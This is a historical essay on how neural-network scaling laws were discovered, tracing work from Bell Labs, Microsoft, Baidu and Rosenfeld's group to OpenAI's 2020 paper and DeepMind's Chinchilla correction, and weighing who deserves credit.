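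In July, two groups of cryptographers proved the same result with help from the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that the groups used the model in different ways. Even if they never spoke to each other, both had consulted the same model. It is debatable whether this counts as two discoveries or as one model producing the same result twice.

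If OpenAI did have its proof ready, the world would probably have learned that VP ≠ VNP at about the same time without Anthropic. But both proofs came from large AI models, and mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for more than forty years without proving it. Without such models, there might have been no proof in 2026.

A multiple therefore suggests that the discovery would have happened without any one of its discoverers, as long as everything they had in common stayed in place. Anthropic and OpenAI share a great deal, including the people who trained GPT-3. Their matching proofs are not evidence that somebody else would have scaled up language models, because both companies are products of the decision to do it. That evidence has to come from people who reached scaling independently, and even Baidu, the usual candidate, once employed Amodei.

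## Who measured scaling before OpenAI, and what Baidu found in 2017

A group at Bell Labs fitted a power law to a neural network's errors in 1993, well before Baidu's researchers did so in 2017. Training a network to read handwritten digits was already too slow to repeat at will. Both groups drew learning curves, which are graphs of a model's error against the number of examples it trained on. Most scaling measurements from before 2019 are curves of this kind. They show that more data helps and sometimes how much, but few show how large the network should be, and none shows how to allocate a fixed amount of computing.

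### Handwritten digits and easily confused words

Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at Bell Labs had 60,000 images of digits. Training a network on all of them could take three weeks, so researchers usually tested new designs on a small sample and kept the one that did best. But the best design for a small sample often wasn't the best for a large one.

In *Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence* (1993), Cortes and colleagues trained each design on several small samples of different sizes, then used the results to predict its error when trained on the full collection. They assumed that the error on new images falls towards a floor as a power of the number of examples. To estimate the floor, they also used the error on the training images, which rises towards the same floor as examples are added, because a network can memorise a few examples more easily than many. If a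 network gets 6 percent of new images and 2 percent of its training images wrong, and the two errors are converging at the same rate, the floor is about 4 percent.

Cortes and colleagues were already using small training runs to predict the results of large ones, but they varied only the amount of data. They kept each network at a fixed size and assumed it was large enough, so their formula could be used to compare two designs but not to calculate how much bigger to make one.

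In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research trained programs to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Earlier work on such problems had typically used about a million words of text. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and all four of their learning methods were still improving at that size. They suggested that the field might do better to spend money on collecting text than on inventing algorithms.

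Banko and Brill plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of words but did not fit a power law to the results. Baidu's researchers later looked at the same results and thought the errors seemed to follow one. They also estimated that for two of the four methods, model size grew as the 0.72 power of the amount of data. So the power law was probably already present in the 2001 results, but nobody had reported it. Banko and Brill's methods were much simpler than the deep networks that people later scaled.

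### Speech and 300 million images

Baidu published its first figures of this kind in December 2015, in its paper on the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2. The authors, listed alphabetically, include Dario Amodei as well as Greg Diamos, who later co-wrote Baidu's 2017 paper. The team trained a network with 68 million parameters on five amounts of recorded speech, from 120 hours to 12,000. As the amount of speech grew, the share of words the network got wrong on ordinary recordings fell from 29.2 percent to 8.5 percent. The paper gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much speech cuts the error rate by about 40 percent.

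That rule fits the second tenfold increase better than the first, which cut the error by more than half. A network of fixed size should improve more slowly like this as it runs out of capacity. In a separate test, the team varied the network's size and found that increasing it from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error from about 10.6 percent to 7.8 percent. They did not combine the two tests in one formula, and they studied only speech. Still, Amodei's name is on these published measurements, and he was being a little modest when he said years later that he hadn't measured things precisely at Baidu.

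Chen Sun and colleagues at Google did something similar for vision in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They trained networks on 10 million to 300 million images, which software had labeled, often wrongly, and tested them on tasks such as finding objects in photographs. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images. A deeper network gained more from the extra images than a shallower one, which hinted that data and network size should grow together.

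Baidu's researchers found the logarithm curious because they expected a power law. Over a range this short, the two can be hard to tell apart. If the exponent were −0.07, going from 10 million images to 300 million would cut the error by 21 percent under a power law and by 24 percent under a logarithmic curve with the same initial slope. The two differ much more over longer ranges, because a logarithmic curve eventually predicts an error below zero, so anyone forecasting the performance of a model a thousand times larger would need to know which was right.

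Other groups were also training on huge collections of images. *Machine Learning Scaling*, Branwen's bibliography, lists work from 2015 and 2018 that used hashtagged photographs, eventually billions of them. It also includes a 2016 paper with a negative result on scaling, which Branwen thinks is wrong, though he isn't sure why. A researcher who read the work available in 2017 would have had good reason to think that more data usually helped, but not that the same simple law held everywhere.

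### How Baidu ran the experiment

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and seven colleagues at Baidu looked for that law in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips, so the team had to run many chips in parallel to finish sooner.

For each field, they took a network design that had recently been among the best and a large dataset. They shuffled the data and cut it into samples, each about twice as large as the one before, and the largest was typically a hundred to a thousand times as large as the smallest. They switched off techniques that restrict what a network can memorise, so that its capacity would depend mainly on its size. They then tested all the networks in a field on the same data, none of which had been used in training.

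With translation from German to English, they began as Cortes had, by keeping the network the same size. The results fitted the formula

error = *a*·*m*ᵇ + *c*

where *m* is the amount of training data. The constant *a* sets the height of the curve and depends on the task and the model. The exponent *b* is negative and sets how steeply the error falls. The last term, *c*, is the error that remains once the network has used up its capacity, however much more data it gets. For networks with 17 million and 48 million parameters, *b* was −0.360 and −0.300.

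A laboratory that collects ten times as much data will normally train a larger network on it, so Hestness and colleagues searched for the network size that gave the lowest error for each sample. They started with a broad search on the smallest sample, used the best size to estimate what the next sample would need, and trained a range of networks around that estimate. In most cases they also tried different training settings. They then joined the best result from each sample into a new curve, which shows what a laboratory can achieve if it chooses its network well.

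This curve followed the plain power law *a*·*m*ᵇ, without *c*. For translation the exponent was −0.128, much gentler than for either fixed network, even though letting the network grow should help. It is gentler because it has to describe the whole curve, whereas in the first formula *b* describes only how fast a network approaches its own floor, and *c* accounts for the rest of the flattening.

### How steep the curves were

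Hestness and colleagues found a power law in every field they tested, but the exponents varied widely. At an exponent of −0.07, near the bottom of the range they reported, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷, or about 0.85, which is a reduction of about 15 percent. A hundred times the data reduces the error by about 28 percent.

The table gives their exponents for the best network at each amount of data, and the consequences of each, calculated in the same way. The last row uses an exponent common in theoretical work, for comparison.

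| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 14% | about 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 19% | about 1,600 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% | about 10 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 51% | about 9 times |
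| Theory | −0.5 | 68% | 4 times |

Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. An exponent of −0.5 means that halving the typical error takes four times as much data, as it does when someone estimates how often a coin lands heads by counting flips. An appendix to the Baidu paper proves this exponent for a simple counting model. On real tasks, error fell much more slowly as data grew. Hestness and colleagues could not explain why their exponents were so small, or why each field had its own, and they asked theorists to try again.

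The exponent also depends on how one counts mistakes. For images, the figure in the table counts an answer as correct only if the network's first guess is right. If any of its top five guesses can be right, the exponent is −0.488, which is close to the theoretical value and well outside the paper's usual range of −0.07 to −0.35.

This makes the language results look worse than they were. The error for speech is the share of characters the network gets wrong, while the error for words is the loss, which is a logarithm. A language model with a loss of 4.00 gives the correct word a geometric average probability of about 1 in 55. If the loss falls by 14 percent to 3.44, the curve looks almost flat, but the probability rises to about 1 in 31.

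### Better designs moved the curve but did not tilt it

The most surprising result was that when Hestness and colleagues compared several network designs in the same domain, a better design lowered the whole curve by a fixed percentage but did not change its slope. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) says that before the 2020s, most of the field was looking for progress through changes in architecture.

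The Baidu researchers, for example, compared two different kinds of network on predicting words and got exponents of −0.066 and −0.070. Increasing one network's depth from two layers to four made its results about 1.5 percent worse but didn't change the relative gain from each increase in data. In speech, Deep Speech 2 and a newer design had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296. Changing the training procedure had a similar effect. For predicting characters, one procedure gave an error about 5 percent lower than the other at every amount of data.

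In the formula, new designs changed *a*, but nobody had found a way to change *b*. A 5 percent improvement from a better design is useful, but at an exponent of −0.094, a laboratory could get the same improvement with about 1.7 times the data. This is good evidence for what Sutton argued two years later, at least for the designs Baidu tried. All its language models were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. The paper does not test the transformer, which Google's researchers had introduced only six months earlier.

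Hestness and colleagues also measured how large the best network was for each amount of data. Its size grew more slowly than the data. For word-level language models the exponent was about 0.69, so the best network for ten times as much text was about five times as large. This is the part of the paper closest to OpenAI's later work, because it lets researchers estimate how large a network to build for the data they plan to collect.

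### The three regions of a learning curve

A power law can't describe the whole curve. Hestness and colleagues divide it into three regions.

In the first region, the network has so little data that it can only guess. When Baidu's image networks were trained on fewer than about 25 examples of each of 1,000 kinds of object, they got about 99.9 percent of their answers wrong, the same as choosing at random. Someone who tested only in this region might conclude that more data doesn't help.

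In the second region, the curve follows a power law. In the third, it flattens as it approaches an error that no amount of data can remove. Some of that remaining error comes from wrong labels, and some is inherent in the task, since even a perfect reader can't always know which word comes next.

None of Baidu's real tasks reached the third region, though the researchers confirmed on artificial problems that it exists. Their curves sometimes bent away from the power law at the largest samples. They suspected the training settings rather than a real limit, and for language, taking larger training steps and processing more examples together closed much of the gap. Networks that were too small also stopped improving before they reached a real limit. In speech, one with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, while one with 6 million kept improving until about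 860 hours.

Anyone who kept the network small would have seen progress stop at one of these false floors and might reasonably have blamed the method. But the measurements could not show how far away the real floor was, because a power law that holds up to one point can still bend after it. Baidu trained its word models on at most 40 percent of a collection of about a billion words, and GPT-3 trained on several hundred times as much text.

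### What Baidu recommended

Most of the paper's advice concerns ordinary research and engineering. Researchers could compare designs on small samples and scale up only the best, as long as the samples were big enough for the models to do better than guessing. They could treat a bend in the curve as a sign that something was wrong with the training. Managers could estimate how much data and computing a target would require before paying for either.

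Hestness and colleagues gave bolder advice to chip designers. If error falls predictably with data and network size, each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain in accuracy. They suggested accepting techniques that make a model up to 20 percent less accurate in exchange for speed, because a larger model trained on more data might recover the lost accuracy. In their own experiments, some networks didn't fit in a chip's memory, and the longest training runs took six weeks.

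"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" concluded that computing should keep growing. It did not propose putting most of a laboratory's machines into one language model, and its results gave a cautious manager a reason not to, because language had the flattest curves. The paper warns that language models would need much more data to improve much, and it calls the potential gains "immense" only if the slope could be made steeper. On these figures, a company planning to buy ten times as much data would have had more reason to buy speech than text.

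Hestness and colleagues also measured only error. They did not look for new abilities of the kind that encouraged Amodei's group in GPT-2.

### How people received it

The paper was circulating outside Baidu within months. The Morning Paper, a blog that explained computer-science research, reviewed it under the paper's own title, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018). The reviewer, who had come across it in Nathan Benaich's summary of AI news for the first quarter of that year, called it a "really wonderful study with far-reaching implications" that might affect some companies' strategy.

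Baidu also published a plain summary, and ETF Trends, a website about investment funds, republished it. In the summary, the researchers said they hoped to start a wider discussion of how to "speed up deep learning progress". They gave no safety reason for the work and did not treat faster progress as a danger in either the paper or the summary.

Anyone at a rival laboratory could therefore have read the results in 2018, but nobody seems to have changed their plans because of them. Baidu itself did not train anything like GPT-3 in the next two years. Branwen recalled that many people arguing about scaling in 2020 had never heard of the paper. Its reputation grew after OpenAI's success. By the winter of 2022 it was on the programme of Irina Rish's university course on scaling laws, according to a student's notes, which share the paper's title, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*.

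### One formula for data and size

The last important measurement before OpenAI's came from Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). Hestness and colleagues had searched for the best network at each amount of data. Rosenfeld's group varied both together and fitted a single formula to all the results. Leaving out a correction for networks that are still guessing, it is

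error = *a*·*D*⁻ᵅ + *b*·*N*⁻ᵝ + *c*

*D* is the amount of data and *N* is the number of parameters, and α and β set how quickly the error falls as each increases. The letters *a* and *b* are now both constants, each setting the size of one term, and *c* is the error that neither more data nor a larger network can remove.

The formula shows which ingredient is holding a model back. In an invented example, the total error is 0.35, of which 0.20 comes from the shortage of data, 0.10 from the small size of the network, and 0.05 from the floor. Unlimited data would still leave an error of 0.15. If the network is a hundred times too small, a developer can learn this from the formula before buying the data.

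Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their formula on several collections of images and text, using several network designs. When they fitted it only to small networks trained on small samples, it predicted the errors of much larger ones fairly accurately. This was a more complete version of what Cortes had tried to do in 1993. However, their largest text collection held only about 100 million words, and they did not work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between data and network size. OpenAI took up that question a few months later.

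### The argument over who was first

The question of whether Baidu had discovered scaling laws before OpenAI reached a wider public in late 2024, after Amodei described his time at Baidu on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* reports a renewed debate in AI circles. People usually credit the scaling law to OpenAI's 2020 paper, but some argued that the groundwork was Chinese.

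The article's evidence is mostly Amodei's own recollection of Baidu's speech networks. That supports a claim about what he noticed in 2014, which is weaker than a claim about what Baidu measured in 2017. The national framing doesn't fit very well either, because Baidu is a Chinese company but Amodei and Diamos worked in its Silicon Valley laboratory.

The strongest claim for Diamos appears in a speaker's biography, MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, which he may not have written himself. It says that at Baidu "he discovered Scaling Laws" and wrote the first paper on them two years before OpenAI, and that this motivated large language models.

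Diamos himself credits the first plot to Jesse Engel, a materials scientist in the laboratory, in Nutanix's 2024 podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*. While working on speech recognition, Engel systematically varied the system's settings and found a simple relationship between its accuracy, its size and the amount of data. Diamos later inherited a group of about 40 researchers and thought the finding was the most interesting thing he had seen. The group spent about a year looking for cases where the relationship failed, in images and language as well as speech, and found none.

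This history is plausible and fits the breadth of the 2017 paper, but some details are unreliable. Diamos dates the paper to 2016, and he says he eventually found a theoretical explanation, whereas the paper leaves the exponents unexplained. He also now says that the group had found a "repeatable recipe for intelligence". The paper uses the word "recipe", but for a way to make models more accurate and products better. The researchers may have had the grander meaning in mind at the time, but they did not publish it.

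His account also complicates the biography, because if Engel drew the first plot, Diamos did not discover the relationship alone. The 2017 paper lists nine authors, with Joel Hestness first and Diamos fourth, and Engel is not among them. Diamos's contribution seems to have been recognising that an odd plot deserved a year of other people's work. That may be the hardest contribution to replace, but it is different from discovering the relationship.

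Baidu's paper appeared in December 2017 and OpenAI's in January 2020, so "two years before OpenAI" is correct. Who was first depends on what counts as a scaling law. If a power law that predicts a neural network's error from the amount of training data is enough, Cortes and colleagues had one 24 years before Baidu. Baidu has the best claim to showing that such laws hold across many kinds of deep learning, including language models, when the network grows with the data. Rosenfeld's group produced the first good formula that combined data and network size. That leaves OpenAI with credit for a set of laws for transformers that includes training compute.

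Scaling researchers today tend to divide the credit similarly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which re-examines a later set of scaling laws from DeepMind, credits Hestness and colleagues, "and soon after" Kaplan and colleagues, with laying the foundation.

The claim that Baidu's paper motivated large language models is much weaker. Diamos says that Amodei "really got it" and took the idea into GPT-2, but Amodei had left Baidu well before the paper came out. Anything he took with him came from what he had seen in the speech work.

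Baidu's researchers did not predict GPT-3, though people credit other forerunners with doing so. Someone who read their paper in 2018 would have learned that a larger language model trained on more text would predictably do better, which is far more than they could have learned from Legg's or Moravec's forecasts. They would also have learned that the improvement was slow and that nobody knew where it would stop. The curve for language modeling was the flattest in the paper, so a reader still needed some other reason to spend millions of dollars on larger language models. But the regularity had already been measured by 2018, which made Kaplan and McCandlish easier to replace as the people who measured it than histories that begin in 2020 suggest.

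## What OpenAI's 2020 paper added and whether it was independent of Baidu's work

Baidu's curves could help a company decide whether to buy more data. OpenAI could collect text cheaply from the web, but it had a limited number of chips. It needed to know how large a network to train before starting a run that it could probably afford only once. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for making this choice. Other laboratories built models in a similar way for two years, until researchers at DeepMind showed that the rule led to models that were too large.

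### Three power laws for language

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had shared. They fitted separate power laws for model size, data and compute. Each law describes how the loss changes when one of the three is scarce and the other two are plentiful.

| Scarce ingredient | Exponent | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
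|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | −0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | −0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | −0.050 | 11% | about a million times |

The law for compute is

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)⁰·⁰⁵⁰

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁰, or about 0.89. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it down to 2.38. This law held while compute grew by a factor of a hundred million. The law for parameters covered a factor of a million, and the law for data a factor of more than a hundred.

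The shape of a network had very little effect on its loss. A network with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. Anyone planning a larger model could therefore focus on its size rather than on most other design choices.

### Planning one enormous run

A training run takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute limits the product of network size and data. With 10²¹ FLOP, a laboratory could train a network of 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. A data curve like Baidu's predicts better results from the first option, but only if the smaller network is large enough to learn from all that text, whereas the law for parameters predicts better results from the second, but only if 17 billion tokens are enough. Baidu's estimate of the best network size doesn't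 show which option is better, because it assumes a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute.

Kaplan and colleagues tracked the loss of each network as it trained and found which size reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The best size grew as the 0.73 power of compute, and the amount of data grew as the 0.27 power. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a network 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

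They also recommended stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. They estimated that researchers usually trained until the loss was within about 2 percent of that level. Training a network 2.7 times as large and stopping early would give the same loss with 65 percent less compute.

The advice was practical because nobody can tune a giant model by training it over and over. OpenAI later planned GPT-4 in a similar way. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss accurately, without looking at partial results from the run. A manager who can make such a prediction takes a much smaller gamble than Amodei did when he asked for 10,000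 chips.

### How OpenAI credited Baidu

Kaplan's team acknowledged the earlier work. They cited Banko and Brill's 2001 study and described Baidu's 2017 paper, together with a 2019 follow-up by three of the same researchers, as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They also pointed out that Baidu had found that data should grow faster than the network, while OpenAI found that it should grow more slowly.

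The OpenAI researchers also acknowledge that Rosenfeld's group had fitted a similar formula for size and data, but they say in a footnote that Rosenfeld's paper appeared after they had completed their own work. That paper came out in September 2019, so if the footnote is right, OpenAI had its main results about four months before it published them.

OpenAI gave Baidu more credit later that year. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) extended the laws to images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They wrote that the study of predictable scaling in modern networks began with Baidu's paper.

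Amodei, an author of both OpenAI papers, was less careful when he spoke about them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said the early 2020 paper "first showed it" for language. If "it" means that a language model's loss follows a power law, he was wrong, because Baidu had tested models that predict words and characters in 2017. Baidu's researchers called their language results the most robust in their paper.

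A narrower version of the claim holds up. DeepMind's researchers, who had no reason to favor OpenAI, credit Kaplan's team with being the first to show a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. Amodei was also speaking off the cuff, and his point was that the same pattern had later appeared outside language.

### DeepMind's correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best model size in three ways.

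- They trained networks of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best size grew as the 0.50 power of compute.
- They chose nine compute budgets and trained networks of many sizes on each. Networks that were too small or too large did worse, so the losses formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. This gave an exponent of 0.49.
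- They fitted one formula to all the results, which gave 0.46.

The formula has the same form as the one Rosenfeld's group had published in 2019:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of data. *E* is the floor, and the other letters are constants. A fixed compute budget is split best when moving a little compute between size and data, in either direction, no longer lowers the loss. That happens when α*A*/*N*ᵅ equals β*B*/*D*ᵝ. Since compute is about 6*ND*, the best *N* grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). If the loss falls equally fast with size and data, α equals β and the exponent is one half.

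The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 looks minor but grows quickly with the budget.

| Increase in compute | OpenAI's rule: network | OpenAI's rule: data | DeepMind's rule: network | DeepMind's rule: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

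Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and two other large models on a wide range of tests, and its smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers adopted this ratio as a rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Following the rule with the same compute would have meant training a network of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

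### Why the two rules differ

Hoffmann's team blamed how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network. The rate normally shrinks towards the end of a run so that the network can settle. OpenAI planned every run to the same length and used losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. The changes at that stage are still large, so the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end there. Hoffmann's team also noted that many of OpenAI's networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

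*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives another explanation. A language model starts with an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. OpenAI left these tables out when it counted parameters, because the trends looked cleaner without them. The tables hold a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can hold most of a small model's.

By Pearce and Song's approximation, a network with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 5.7 million in all, and one with 100 million has about 122 million. The non-embedding parameters, which OpenAI counted, grow a hundredfold, while the total grows only about 21-fold. Someone who fits a line to small networks counted this way will therefore overestimate how fast the best network size grows with compute.

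To test this, Pearce and Song started with DeepMind's formula, simulated networks in OpenAI's range of sizes, and left embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five very small networks and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from OpenAI's learning-rate schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but under Hoffmann's explanation it should have fallen.

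This is strong evidence that embeddings caused much of the error, but the largest of those five networks had only 4.6 million parameters. Henighan and colleagues' results also don't quite fit this explanation. They cut each image into tokens with only 256 possible colour values, so the embedding tables must have been small, yet they still found exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. Images may differ from text, or something else in OpenAI's method may also have raised the exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the bias to OpenAI's use of early results from networks that had not finished learning.

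Researchers have since found problems with some of DeepMind's numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues attempted a replication in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and disputed the narrow margins of error that DeepMind gave for its formula. Their corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46, which brings the formula closer to DeepMind's other two methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that DeepMind's published parameter counts differ by up to 15 percent from those given by a standard formula. When they repeated the analysis with different counts, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

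Many developers now deliberately go well past that ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer.

### Credit for a result that was partly wrong

Kaplan's team deserve credit for showing that loss falls smoothly as laboratories add compute, over a far wider range than anyone had tested before 2020. They also asked how to divide compute between model size and training data, but their advice was mistaken, and DeepMind later gave a better answer.

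The mistake did not greatly increase the compute needed for any one model. Besiroglu's corrected formula implies that GPT-3 used roughly 1.6 times as much compute as a well-proportioned model would have needed to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that a model 2.2 times too large would need only 20 percent more compute. So OpenAI could get the proportions wrong and still train a very good model, as long as it was willing to pay for a very large run.

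They had also warned about both weak points. They listed as caveats that the best learning rate may be different for short runs and that they had not tested higher ones. They also noticed that their laws for compute and data contradict each other if extended far enough, because the predicted loss eventually falls below what so little data should allow. They put the crossing point at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and said this was many orders of magnitude away from their own models. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced about four months later, used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

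Henighan's team found a similar contradiction with images and suggested that the best balance between model size and data might change at larger scales. But they also found nearly the same exponent, about 0.7, for images, video and mathematics, and took this as a sign that the finding for language applied generally. Kaplan and McCandlish led both papers and used similar methods in each, so the agreement was weak evidence that the method was sound.

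The mistake is useful as evidence of influence because laboratories working independently are less likely to share an error than a correct result. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues say that many developers were following Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training setup. If those laboratories had each measured the best balance between model size and data, they probably would not have settled on such similar amounts of text. So the OpenAI work shaped how rivals built their models after 2020, although they might have built large models anyway.

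The rule's influence matters more than its accuracy to the question of blame. The rule was to put most extra compute into larger networks, and many laboratories did. But this made their models somewhat worse than they could have been for the same money, so a critic who thinks the paper sped up AI should lower the estimated speedup slightly.

### The people who moved

Merton's argument about multiples requires discoveries to be independent, but several people connect the laboratories in this case. The most important is Amodei. Big Technology reports that Diamos looked at code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged Baidu's team to hire him. Amodei joined Baidu in November 2014, later spent ten months at Google Brain, and moved to OpenAI in 2016.

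Amodei told Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* that his job at Baidu was to build the best possible speech-recognition system, with plenty of data and chips. He could just add layers, train for longer and see what happened, whereas an academic would have needed a clever new idea. The results were very consistent, though he assumed this was true only of speech.

Then, shortly before OpenAI began, Sutskever told Amodei that the models "just want to learn", which Amodei took to mean that the pattern was general. He says he later saw it in the game Dota and in robotics. His belief in scaling therefore came partly from Baidu's laboratory and partly from Sutskever, who had reached a similar view elsewhere.

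Other researchers seem to have followed similar routes. Two of the nine names on Baidu's *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, also appear on Google's T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). A third, Heewoo Jun, appears on Henighan and colleagues' paper at OpenAI. The only evidence here is that the names match, but three coincidences in such a small field would be surprising.

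Jun probably did not bring the idea of scaling laws to OpenAI. He is not an author of the January 2020 paper, and his listed tasks on the later one were video models, image encoding and preparing data. Still, of the two papers, only the one with a Baidu researcher among its authors traces the subject's beginning to Baidu.

Two weaker links rest only on an initial and a surname. An "R. Child" co-wrote a 2017 speech-recognition paper that Baidu's scaling researchers drew on, and Rewon Child is an author of OpenAI's January 2020 paper. An "E. Elsen" worked with Diamos on the first Deep Speech paper, and Erich Elsen is an author of DeepMind's correction. If both matches are right, people from the same speech work contributed to Baidu's law, OpenAI's law and the correction.

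### One discovery or several

OpenAI's measurements look independent of Baidu's. OpenAI used transformers instead of recurrent networks, trained them on a different collection of text, and came to the opposite conclusion about how data and size should grow together. A team that was copying would have been unlikely to reverse one of the main results. OpenAI's researchers could also build on their own earlier work. In 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei published a study across a wide variety of tasks of how many training examples a network should process before each adjustment. The 2020 paper uses the method from that study to estimate how much compute a run needs.

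In both projects, however, the idea of looking for such laws goes back to Baidu's speech laboratory. Kaplan's team had read Baidu's paper by the time they published, though they don't say when they first saw it. Even if they found it late, Amodei had seen the smooth trends himself at Baidu, and he "provided guidance throughout the project" at OpenAI.

Whether this counts as a multiple discovery depends on which person or group one removes from the history. Baidu would probably still have published its paper without Amodei, since Diamos credits the work to Engel and his own group. But both papers might have come later if Baidu's speech laboratory had not existed, because there would have been no Baidu team and Amodei would have started somewhere else. The two papers are therefore good evidence that others would have found this regularity without Amodei, but weaker evidence that it would have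 been found without the laboratory.

Rosenfeld's team is a better candidate for having independently discovered part of what OpenAI found. Both teams produced a formula that combines model size and the amount of data, and they published about four months apart. OpenAI says it had finished its work before it could have seen Rosenfeld's version. No member of Rosenfeld's group appears on the Baidu or OpenAI papers. However, both teams built on Baidu's paper, which Rosenfeld's thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), describes as the work most relevant to its own. If OpenAI had never studied scaling, researchers would still have had such a formula in 2019.

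The rule for dividing compute has no equally clear counterpart in other work, so it is OpenAI's strongest claim to originality, although it turned out to be wrong. Kaplan's team mention "some parallels" with Aran Komatsuzaki's 2019 paper *One Epoch Is All You Need*, including power-law training curves. DeepMind answered the question of how to divide compute two years later, but it started from OpenAI's paper, so its work doesn't show that it would have studied the question independently.

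The evidence fits a mixture of the two stories. A hunch about scale spread from Sutskever and from people who left Baidu for other jobs, while separate teams made measurements to test it. The measurements look easier to replace than the hunch, because once a few people suspected that error followed a simple law, a competent group with enough chips could check it within a year or so, as Diamos says his group did.

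### Who did what at OpenAI

The January 2020 paper briefly states what each of its ten authors contributed. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research. Tom Henighan ran the comparison with recurrent networks. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford built the fast version of the transformer used in the experiments, and Radford also prepared the text datasets with Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess.

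This supports giving Kaplan and McCandlish the largest share of the credit for the laws. It also suggests that Amodei slightly overstated his own role when he told Patel that over the years he "would be the one who would formalize a lot of these things". He may have meant his memos or the way he organised the research, but if he meant the equations, the statement is evidence that Kaplan and McCandlish did that work.

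A list of tasks doesn't show how hard each person would have been to replace. The team could not have trained so many networks without a fast transformer, but four people at OpenAI worked on that, and three might have been enough. Kaplan and McCandlish had unusual skills for the time. Kaplan was a physicist, and the paper compares its laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas without following each molecule. Other physicists could have fitted the curves, but few of them had access to OpenAI's computers.

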